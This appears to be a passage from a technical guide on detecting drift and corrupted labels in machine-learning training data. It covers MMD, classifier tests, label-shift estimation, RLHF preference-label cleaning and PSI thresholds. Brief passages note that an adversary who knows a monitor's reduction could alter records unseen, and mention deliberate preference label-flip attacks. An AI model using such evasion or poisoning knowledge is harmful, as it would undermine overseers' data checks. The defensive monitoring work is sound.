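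TensorFlow's validation tool uses L-infinity for categories and an approximate Jensen-Shannon divergence for numbers, which it first sorts into bins. Google's data warehouse, BigQuery, offers the same checks, and Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* lists a default L-infinity threshold of 0.3. That threshold is so lenient that a country supplying 20% of the records could disappear without a warning.

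For binned numbers, Jensen-Shannon and KS both reach their maximum once two distributions no longer overlap, so a change of units from days to hours may get the same score as a change from days to seconds. The Wasserstein distance would be larger for the change to seconds, because it keeps growing as the distributions move apart.

### Many columns at once

Suppose a faulty script sorts a table's column of page ages without moving the other columns. Each column still contains the same values, so every measure described so far is zero, but the ages are now matched to the wrong pages. To detect this, a test has to compare whole records.

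Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does so with a kernel, a formula for how similar two records are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades, and a usual rule of thumb is to set it to the median distance between records. The statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

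If the average similarities are 0.50 and 0.52 within the two batches and 0.48 between them, then MMD² is 0.06. When both batches come from the same distribution, records are on average as similar to the other batch as to their own, so MMD² is close to zero.

Whether 0.06 is large depends on the data, so the team uses a permutation test. A program pools all the records, shuffles the labels "reference" and "new" among them, and recomputes the statistic. If it does this 999 times and 11 of the shuffles give a value of at least 0.06, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.2%. The method works for any statistic, including Wasserstein-1, but it assumes that records are independent. If 20 customers sent 50 messages each, shuffling treats the batch as 1,000 independent records, and the p-value comes out too small.

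MMD compares every pair of records, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. Two batches of 10,000 records contain about 200 million pairs. To reduce the computation, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, a 2026 paper on AI monitoring, replaces the kernel with an approximation that uses 500 random features. On synthetic embeddings of 768 numbers, with 500 records per group, the approximation led to the same decision as exact MMD in all three scenarios tested. Three synthetic scenarios are limited evidence, but the approximation reduces computation enough to be worth trying.

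An engineer can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. The engineer splits both batches in half, trains the classifier on the first halves to predict which batch a record came from, and measures its accuracy on the second halves. If nothing has changed, the classifier's predictions are no better than chance, and the number of correct answers among N held-out records, half old and half new, follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 1,000 held-out records, the expected number of correct answers is 500 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so 532 correct is just significant at the 5% level.

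Training the classifier takes time, and it needs a fair amount of data to do better than guessing. But it can find complicated changes that nobody thought to measure, and an engineer can use its most confident predictions to see which records look new. The engineer must first remove dates, running ID numbers and anything else that is bound to differ between batches, or the classifier will separate the batches perfectly using those fields alone. DataEval's version reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model rates a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

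### Why reduce the data first

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Testing each number separately requires 3,072 tests, each with a very strict threshold. Comparing whole photographs with MMD avoids that problem, but kernel tests such as MMD lose power as the number of dimensions grows. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore studied the effect of first reducing each record to a few informative numbers.

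One way is to run each record through a classifier that the team already has. A digit classifier turns an image into ten probabilities, one per digit, and the team then tests those ten columns instead of hundreds of pixels. If the inputs in two batches have the same distribution, so do the outputs of any fixed model. A real difference in the outputs therefore proves that the inputs differ. (Under further assumptions, the outputs also allow an estimate of how often each label occurs.)

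Two batches of inputs can differ even when the classifier's outputs don't. A spam filter that checks only for links gives the same outputs whether messages are in English or Portuguese, so a change of language would go unnoticed. Like the embedding model used for clustering, the classifier has to stay the same for both batches.

Other reductions do not need labels. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data varies most, and a random projection combines the original numbers with random weights. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress a record and then rebuild it. The compressed version serves as the short list of numbers.

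### The 2018–2019 comparison

Rabanser and colleagues released their study in 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They kept a clean validation set as the reference, altered the test set, and compared the reference with samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images at a 5% significance level.

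Some of the simulated shifts added random noise to the images, and others rotated, moved and enlarged them, both at three strengths. One shift removed images of a single class, and another used adversarial images, which contain small alterations designed to fool a classifier. The researchers also combined class changes with image changes. They applied most alterations to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

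The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected, averaged over all types of shift. "Separate KS tests" means running one test per number and raising an alarm if any p-value falls below 5% divided by the number of tests.

| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, separate KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, separate KS tests | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
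| Raw pixels, separate KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier's top answer only, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was to test each of an ordinary image classifier's output probabilities separately. Using only the classifier's top answer discarded much of the information and lowered detection at 10,000 images from 79% to 57%. The researchers were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the strict threshold. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones was nearly useless with 10 images but improved steadily with more data.

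Detection rates varied widely among the shifts included in these averages. The best method detected a test set containing only zeros, some of them rotated and moved, every time with 20 or more images. It detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class is the closest of these shifts to a silent deletion, and the method detected it 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The misses are understandable, since removing a tenth of the zeros only lowers their share from 10% to about 9%.

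Detection also depended on how many records a shift affected. When it affected only a tenth of them, the best method detected 25% of shifts with 100 images, 54% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers might work better here. Most silent changes that come from one faulty source among many would look like this, so 66% is probably more useful than 79% to a team monitoring training data. Both figures depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so neither is a general estimate of power.

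They also tested the unaltered datasets and found a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, which people usually treat as random samples of the same data. Many of the images the old-versus-new classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see and did not harm accuracy.

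### Does the shift matter?

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the records that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently called new. They obtained correct labels for those records, measured the existing model's accuracy on them, and considered the shift harmful if accuracy was poor. The check needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the records, or roughly 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

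A detected shift does not always reduce a classifier's accuracy. With COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, the researchers used angles from 0° to 175° as old data and 180° to 355° as new data. The tests correctly found a difference, but the classifier recognised the objects just as well from the new angles. In a medium-strength distortion of MNIST, by contrast, accuracy on the most unusual images was well below normal, and the researchers counted the shift as harmful.

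The check measures how well an existing model performs on the new inputs. For training data, the team also wants to know what a model trained on those inputs will learn, which the check doesn't measure. The labels must also come from someone independent of the pipeline, because the fault may have affected the batch's own labels.

Later work has tried other ways to estimate the damage. *TabMF* (2026) represents each table as a single embedding and measures the distance between two tables' embeddings. Across nine prediction tasks, the rank correlation between this distance and the known loss of accuracy was 0.933, compared with 0.850 for the best earlier method. Nine tasks are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that some distances track loss of accuracy fairly well. Average accuracy can also stay steady while accuracy falls for a minority. *Who experiences large model decay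 and why?* (2025) therefore tests whether accuracy has changed in any subgroup, and whether changes in inputs or in outcomes explain the difference.

A harmless result does not rule out tampering. Rabanser and colleagues state that their approach is "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". Any reduction gives many different records the same short description, so someone who knows the reduction can change the records without changing their descriptions. The researchers thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident. Their best method detected 90% of the adversarial shifts at 10,000 images, but those images were designed to fool an image classifier, not to escape the monitor.

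### What later studies add for text

The 2018–2019 study used only images and left language for future work. Text has since become easier to test because teams can run the same tests on document embeddings.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares several tests on abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, using embeddings from the multilingual-e5-large model. The paper's own test counts the reference documents whose nearest neighbour is another reference document. With 500 reference and 500 new documents from the same distribution, the expected count is 500 × 499/999, or about 250. A higher count means that the reference documents cluster together, away from the new ones.

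Most of the tests, including MMD, rarely missed the difference once samples were of moderate size. False alarms were a bigger problem. The nearest-neighbour test has a formula for its p-value, but on real embeddings its false-alarm rate could differ from the intended 5%. Shuffling the labels, as in the permutation test above, brought the rate back close to 5% and kept most of the test's power, so permutation is the better choice for text embeddings even when a formula is available. GPT-4 had written every document in the new batch in this experiment, so the tests may be less reliable at detecting a change that affects only a few percent of documents.

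No test was best in every comparison. On synthetic data with 250 records per batch, Zakharov and colleagues found that MMD and Hotelling's test, which compares averages, were best when the average changed. When only the spread changed, their nearest-neighbour test was best and MMD came second. MMD seems like a sensible default if the batches are small enough to make computing it practical.

Classifiers trained to tell datasets apart also work well on text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a language model with 160 million parameters to identify which of several public web datasets a passage came from. The datasets included C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which their makers filtered and deduplicated in broadly similar ways. The classifier was consistently accurate on unseen passages, and people did much worse. A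 classifier could therefore detect a change to a filtering program that an engineer reading a sample of documents would miss. A much smaller classifier may be enough. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) measures the gap between two sets of text with a model of only two transformer blocks, the repeating units of a language model. The researchers train it from scratch so that text from earlier training cannot influence the result.

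An embedding summarises a whole document, so a narrow change can get lost in it. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A classifier then used the answers to separate old records from new ones. The researchers compared this method with classifiers that used embeddings directly and with distance scores fixed in advance.

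When the share of reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the questions detected the change fastest. A fixed score based on example sentences about atmosphere was slow, even though it targeted the right change. For bird photographs with more yellow bills or white crowns, combining the questions with embeddings was fastest. The third test used real clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a software update that restructured and shortened them. Embeddings detected this broad change sooner than the questions did, but the hospital's staff found the questions more useful because the answers showed them what had changed.

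## Checking labels for shifts and flips

The simplest way to check labels, which the tests so far ignore, is to count them.

### Comparing label counts

Suppose a hospital is training a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Doctors labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays in the reference batch as pneumonia, and 260 of the 2,000 in a new batch. The contingency table below shows these counts, with the expected counts for a chi-squared test in brackets.

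| Batch | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1,000 (1,050) | 9,000 (8,950) | 10,000 |
| New | 260 (210) | 1,740 (1,790) | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,260 | 10,740 | 12,000 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. For pneumonia in the new batch, that is 2,000 × 1,260 / 12,000 = 210. The chi-squared statistic, calculated the same way as for the device types earlier, is 16.0. Chance alone produces a value at least this large about 0.006% of the time.

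The share of pneumonia labels has therefore almost certainly risen, from 10% to about 13%. But the table can't show whether more patients have pneumonia or the doctors have started labeling milder cases as pneumonia.

### Estimating label frequencies from a classifier's outputs

A fixed classifier can provide a second estimate of how common each label should be. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Since the classifier hasn't changed, the X-rays it receives must have. The classifier makes mistakes, so 5% is not the true rate of pneumonia.

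Their method, black-box shift estimation, corrects for those mistakes. It needs the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label, which the team measures on held-out reference data. If p refers to the reference batch, q to the new batch and ŷ to the classifier's answer, then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

where the sum covers every true label y. The team can count the classifier's answers in the new batch to get q(ŷ), and the confusion matrix supplies p(ŷ | y). Only the label frequencies q(y) are unknown. There are as many equations as labels, so the team can solve them by inverting the matrix.

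With two labels, the solution is a short formula. Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly clears:

true share = (predicted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier is right for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of patients without it. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it predicts pneumonia for 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of patients. If the predicted share then rises to 26%, the true share has risen to (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 20%. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this method in 1966.

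The method rests on three assumptions:

- **The change is a label shift.** X-rays within each class must look as they did before. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the predicted share will rise without any more pneumonia.
- **The reference batch contains every label that occurs in the new one.** The confusion matrix has no information about a disease that the classifier has never met.
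- **The confusion matrix is invertible.** A classifier that guesses at random has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

A classifier that is only slightly better than guessing is also of little use. With 2,000 X-rays, the predicted share has a standard error of about one percentage point. The standard error of the estimated true share is then 1.2 points for the classifier above, but it would be 11 points if sensitivity and specificity were both 55%.

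The team can partly test the first assumption. It weights each reference record by the estimated ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one, so pneumonia cases would count double if pneumonia had become twice as common. If the assumption holds, the weighted reference inputs should resemble the new inputs, which the team can check with a kernel test such as MMD.

Lipton and colleagues designed the method for new data without labels. Training data usually has labels, so the team can compare the estimate with them. Suppose that both shares were 10% in the reference batch:

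| Estimated from the classifier | Recorded labels | Candidate explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | A real label shift |
| 20% | 10% | Relabelling, concept shift, or inputs that look different within a class |
| 10% | 20% | Relabelling, or a new labelling guideline |
| 10% | 10% | No change, or equal numbers of flips in each direction |

The second row is worth investigating, and the quickest way to start is to have a doctor reread a random sample of the X-rays that the classifier labels as pneumonia but that aren't recorded as pneumonia.

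### Swaps that leave the counts unchanged

Suppose a batch has 50,000 spam messages and 50,000 harmless ones, and someone flips the labels of 1,000 messages from each group. The label counts and the inputs stay the same, as in the earlier concept-shift example, so the team has to compare each label with a classifier's prediction for the same message.

Suppose a reference classifier, which the team trained on trusted data and then froze, normally disagrees with 5% of labels. After the swap it disagrees with 5% of the 98,000 untouched labels (4,900) and 95% of the 2,000 flipped ones (1,900). That makes 6,800 disagreements, or 6.8%. In general, if the classifier normally disagrees with a share e of two-class labels and someone flips a share f at random, the new disagreement rate is

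d = e + f(1 − 2e)

If we know the normal rate of 5% exactly, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000), or 0.069 percentage points, and the rise of 1.8 points is 26 standard errors. More realistically, the 5% comes from a reference batch of the same size and has its own chance error. The standard error of the difference is then 0.105 points, and the rise is 17 standard errors, which still rules out chance. But if someone flipped only 20 labels, the rate would rise by 0.018 points, far too little to notice.

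The formula assumes that flips are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, which is optimistic for human errors. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) ranked records by the probability a language model assigned to their labels, lowest first. Random flips were easy to detect this way, but real annotators' errors were harder to separate from correct labels because people tend to make mistakes on ambiguous records. Human errors would therefore raise the disagreement rate by less than the same number of random flips.

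A single classifier's disagreement with a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image dataset that people have relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among photographs where one common classifier disagreed with the label, 28% of the labels were wrong, so most of the disagreements were the classifier's mistakes. Where all 66 classifiers in a group disagreed with the label, 61% of the labels were wrong. The correct answer is sometimes debatable, since the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

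The batch check depends on the change in the disagreement rate, so a steady number of classifier mistakes does not affect the result. But if the new inputs are harder, the rate will rise even when every label is correct, so the team should run the input tests on the same batch before blaming the annotators.

### Checking each annotator, source and class

Errors from one source are easier to detect in that source's labels than in the whole batch. Suppose one annotator labels 1,000 of the 100,000 messages and flips 200 of those labels. The overall disagreement rate rises from 5% to 5.18%, which is less than two standard errors of the difference. The annotator's own rate rises from 5% to 23%, or 26 standard errors. Comparing annotators with their own past rates is fairest, because some may receive harder records. Testing hundreds of annotators, like testing many columns, requires a stricter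 threshold.

The same applies to sources. If one supplier's script swaps 0 and 1, the disagreement rate for that supplier jumps from 5% to 95%, even if its share of the batch is too small to change the overall rate much.

For class labels, the team should tabulate the classifier's predictions against the recorded labels and compare the table with the one for the reference batch to see which labels are being changed to which. For example, if someone relabels a fifth of the cats in an image dataset as dogs, the predictions match the remaining "cat" labels as often as before, but more of the images labelled "dog" are classified as cats.

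In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated this kind of one-sided error by flipping 20% of the labels in one class. An influence function estimates how much each training record affects a model's predictions. In a chest X-ray dataset, the flipped records consistently had higher influence scores than the others, so a team could review the highest-scoring records first.

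### When the classifier learned from the wrong labels

The reference classifier is useful only if its training labels were right. If it was trained on swapped labels, its predictions will match them, for the same reason that the spam filter in the first section passed its held-out test. Chong and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they added realistic human errors to a dataset of tweets. With the more systematic errors, the model's accuracy appeared to rise when they measured it against the corrupted labels but fell when they measured it against the correct ones.

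A team with no trusted older data can use cross-validation. The team splits the data into, for example, five parts, trains a model on four of them, and compares the model's predictions with the labels in the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn compares every label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on it. The weakness is that each model has still been trained on similar errors in the other four parts.

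In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the earlier comparison, and let each method flag as many labels as there were errors. Cross-validation missed 9% of the wrong labels when they were spread evenly over the other classes. It missed 33% when every mislabeled example of a class got the same wrong label, because a model can learn a consistent mistake.

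Their most reliable method trains one model on all the data and averages its predictions over the course of training. Networks tend to learn the main pattern before they memorise individual wrong labels, so the average preserves some of the model's early disagreement with those labels. This method missed 6% of the consistent flips and 7% of the evenly spread ones. The best method for each dataset still missed 13% to 33% of real errors. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, can also help, according to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025).

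It is safer to train a classifier on a trusted batch, freeze it, store its hash, and retrain it only on batches that have passed review. Cross-validation can still find individual errors, but a low disagreement rate is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

### Preferences between two answers

Developers of language models also collect preference labels. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

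If each record stores one chosen answer and one rejected answer, label counts can't reveal a flip, because a script that swapped the two columns would leave the counts unchanged. Instead, the team can track how often the chosen answer is the longer one, or how often a fixed reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for individual flipped labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They flipped 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Then they estimated how much each training record worsened the reward model's performance on a small trusted set. A random flipped record had a worse estimated effect than a random unflipped one 80% of the time in the length test and 71%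 in the flattery test.

The method also found errors in the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious records to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random records. Of the other suspicious labels, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting or flipping them all automatically would be a mistake. The trusted set also has to resemble the training data. When it came from another dataset, performance on length fell from 80% to 62%.

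Studies seem to disagree on whether to flip or remove suspicious preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) took the same Anthropic dataset and flipped the 25% of labels that didn't match a model's output. The language model trained on the result did better than one trained on the original labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removal generally worked better than flipping.

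These results are compatible, because *RLTHF* compared flipping only with doing nothing. In Yeh and Li's experiments on the Anthropic data, a committee of six reward models voted on each label. Flipping the labels that a majority disputed raised the trained model's average score from 6.00 to 7.01, while removing those records instead raised it to 7.29. On a separate safety dataset, flipping cut the score from 6.32 to 3.18, while removal raised it to 8.48. Removal seems the safer default. Many disputed records had a vague prompt or two bad answers, so neither label was right. Yeh and Li also note that without a known correct answer, nobody can measure how many bad labels a method misses or how many good ones it discards.

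Annotators may form some preferences only when asked for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In one dataset, annotators' scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. Showing annotators the same item twice is a useful check because it doesn't require a correct answer, but it won't catch someone who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else.

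Dropping inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's labels. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A team that adds such a filter without recording it has silently changed its labels.

Developers also differ on whether annotators should agree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers banned a few very poor annotators but otherwise did not filter by agreement, because they hoped diverse data would be just as valuable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability and adjusts training accordingly. This method requires several annotations per item, which few public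 datasets have.

Other methods try to make training tolerate flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents a method designed for a limited number of flips, including deliberate ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows the chance of a flip to vary from record to record. Such methods may protect the model, but the team still needs a separate check to detect label changes.

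Annotators can also keep agreeing with each other while their standards shift together. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, but they have not yet measured the effect. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators, so a team may be able to compare labels by date even if it can't compare them by annotator. A team could also send its annotators the same set of comparisons every month and test whether the answers change. Because the comparisons stay the same, any lasting change must come from the annotators, their instructions or the software that records their choices.

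## Setting alarm thresholds

The tests in the last two sections produce distances, p-values and disagreement rates, but a team still has to decide which values should trigger an alarm. The best-known ready-made thresholds come from banking, where their weaknesses are well documented.

### The population stability index

A credit scorecard is a model that estimates how likely a customer is to default on a loan. Scorecards are expensive to build, so banks keep them for a long time and regularly check whether current customers still resemble the ones in the original data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

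PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of reference records in category i, and pᵢ is the share in the new batch. The index is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. For small changes, it is about eight times the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Numeric columns need bins first. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the common procedure, which is to divide the reference data into about ten bins of equal size and count the new records in the same bins.

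By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change that someone should look into, and above 0.25 means a substantial change that may call for a new model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who did not derive them from any false-alarm rate. They are still widely used. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index* page repeats them, and MathWorks added a PSI function to MATLAB in 2026. According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), a high PSI may lead a bank to open an internal investigation or the Federal Reserve to audit the bank.

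The limits are lenient. The PSI for the earlier device example is 0.026, so the column counts as stable under the rule, although its chi-squared p-value was about 0.2%. If half the spam filter's messages normally contain links, that share would have to reach 66% before the PSI passed 0.1, and 74% before it passed 0.25.

The choice of bins also affects the PSI. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten groups each start with 10% of customers, then shift to shares that alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, which counts as a substantial change. If the bank merges neighbouring groups in pairs, each of the five new groups holds 20% of customers both before and after the shift, and the PSI is zero.

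### How large PSI gets by chance

When nothing has changed, the PSI of two batches with n and m records in k categories behaves roughly like

(1/n + 1/m) × χ²ₖ₋₁

where χ²ₖ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins there are nine degrees of freedom, and such a variable exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. For two batches of 100 records, the 95% limit is therefore 0.02 × 16.9, or 0.34. The table gives the limit for other sizes, along with how often an unchanged column would break the rule of thumb.

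| Records in each batch | 95% limit for PSI | Unchanged column exceeds 0.1 | Unchanged column exceeds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | Almost never | Almost never |

The formula is rough for small batches. For batches of 50 new records compared with a fixed reference, it also predicts that 19% of unchanged batches will exceed a PSI of 0.25, but 23.6% did in simulations by Potgieter and colleagues. The formula is accurate for larger batches. When du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million unchanged batches at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records, the PSI never reached 0.1.

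The same shift can also trigger an alarm in a small batch but not in a large one. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a shift across ten bins with a true PSI of 0.1, well below the 0.25 threshold at which a bank would rebuild its model. The measured PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of batches with 50 records, but in only 0.03% of batches with 500. Under this rule, a bank with few customers would often rebuild its model unnecessarily.

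For small batches, a team can find a better limit by simulation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that works for almost any measure. To apply it to the PSI, a program randomly draws as many records as the new batch contains, using the reference batch's proportions, and computes the PSI. It repeats this thousands of times and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The method treats the reference proportions as exact, so if the reference batch is also small, the program should redraw the reference batch each time too.

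### Empty bins

PSI is infinite when a category is missing from one batch, which can happen without any real change. In a simulation of 10,000 customers by du Pisanie and colleagues, the distribution of outstanding balances stayed the same, but a few customers in the second sample had very large balances, in a bin that was empty in the first sample. This made the PSI infinite, although the two samples overlapped by more than 99%.

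Automatic binning makes empty bins more common. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports simulations with bell-shaped data in which the software chose the bins. Only 4 of 1,800 comparisons had no empty bin and gave a usable PSI. The paper's remedy is to add one record, spread evenly over all the bins, before taking the logarithm.

The choice of remedy matters most when a category vanishes. Suppose ten categories each supply a tenth of 10,000 records, and one is missing from a new batch of the same size. The version of the formula that Potgieter and colleagues use skips any category that is empty in the new batch, so it gives a PSI of 0.01, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb. Spreading one extra record over the bins gives a PSI of about 1. Before relying on any PSI tool, an engineer should delete a category from a test batch and check the result. Listing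 new and missing categories separately is also sensible, because the first few "us" codes in a country column are worth knowing about even if they barely affect the index.

### Significant but tiny differences

A team could replace the rule of thumb with the 95% limits above, but like any significance test, these flag trivial changes in large batches. For example, du Pisanie and Visagie started with ten groups, each holding 10% of the records, and changed one to 9.5% and another to 10.5%. With 100,000 records, a PSI test at the 5% level detected this more than 99.9% of the time. They doubted that many practitioners would call the change substantial.

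The KS test behaves the same way. Its 5% limit falls from 0.061 for two batches of 1,000 records to 0.0019 for two batches of a million. At the larger size, the test would raise an alarm if just 0.2% of the records moved from a page age below 30 days to one above it. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the KS p-value is 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change even though the change is too small to matter much.

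The p-value also only compares the difference with the variation expected if both batches were random samples from one fixed population, which is a narrower question than the team usually has. Monday's and Tuesday's users are never quite the same population, and in a batch of a million that ordinary difference is easily large enough to detect.

### Requiring a minimum size

One solution is to raise an alarm only if a change is both statistically significant and larger than some minimum. The significance test prevents false alarms in small batches, and the minimum prevents alarms about trivial changes in large ones. Several proposals show that choosing the minimum is difficult.

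Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing the change in each category's share by √(q(1 − q)), the standard deviation of a single record's membership in the category, and averaging the results weighted by share. The change from 50% to 50.5% scores 0.01 whether there are a thousand customers or a million. The researchers suggest 0.1 as the minimum for practical importance. But in their third simulation, they moved about five percentage points of customers between groups in six columns, and four columns scored below 0.1. They used 0.05 for that experiment instead. The PSI for the six columns ranged from 0.008 to 0.024, so the usual rule would have missed all six changes, while the average predicted default rate rose from 9.9% to 10.7%.

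They also suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two batches' shares in each category and adds these up. An overlap of 0.95 means that 5% of the records in one batch would have to change category to match the other. A manager can judge whether 5% is too much, but not whether a PSI of 0.02 is.

du Pisanie and Visagie build the minimum into the test itself. The team first chooses the largest relative change it will tolerate in any category, say 20%, so that a category with a tenth of the records may vary between 8% and 12%. The test then asks whether the true change is larger than that. The measured change includes some chance variation, so it has to exceed the tolerance by a margin. With ten equal categories, six of which the bank cares about, the limits are:

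| Records in the new batch | Measured relative change needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 21% |

As batches grow, a limit that includes a tolerance settles just above that tolerance, while the ordinary 95% limit shrinks towards zero. It works less well for small categories, where chance alone can cause a large relative change. In one of the simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, an income group with about 3% of customers grew by 0.7 percentage points through chance, a relative change of 24%, which would exceed a simple 20% limit.

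Potgieter and colleagues propose a similar test with two tolerances and three outcomes: carry on, watch more closely, or rebuild the model. In their main example, a change within the smaller tolerance has at most a 5% chance of triggering a rebuild, and a change that reaches twice that tolerance in every category has about a 10% chance of going unnoticed. Keeping these two risks separate is useful because an unnecessary rebuild and a missed change have different consequences.

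The method's recommended tolerances are proportional to the sampling error, so they shrink as batches grow. With 10,000 customers in 20 equal groups, the smaller tolerance is 0.15 percentage points. In one real portfolio of that size, the groups had between 440 and 572 customers instead of 500 each, and the test result indicated a rebuild at a PSI of 0.0045. With a million customers, the tolerance would be a tenth as large. The method also allows a fixed tolerance, and a team using it on large batches should set one based on how much change its model can withstand.

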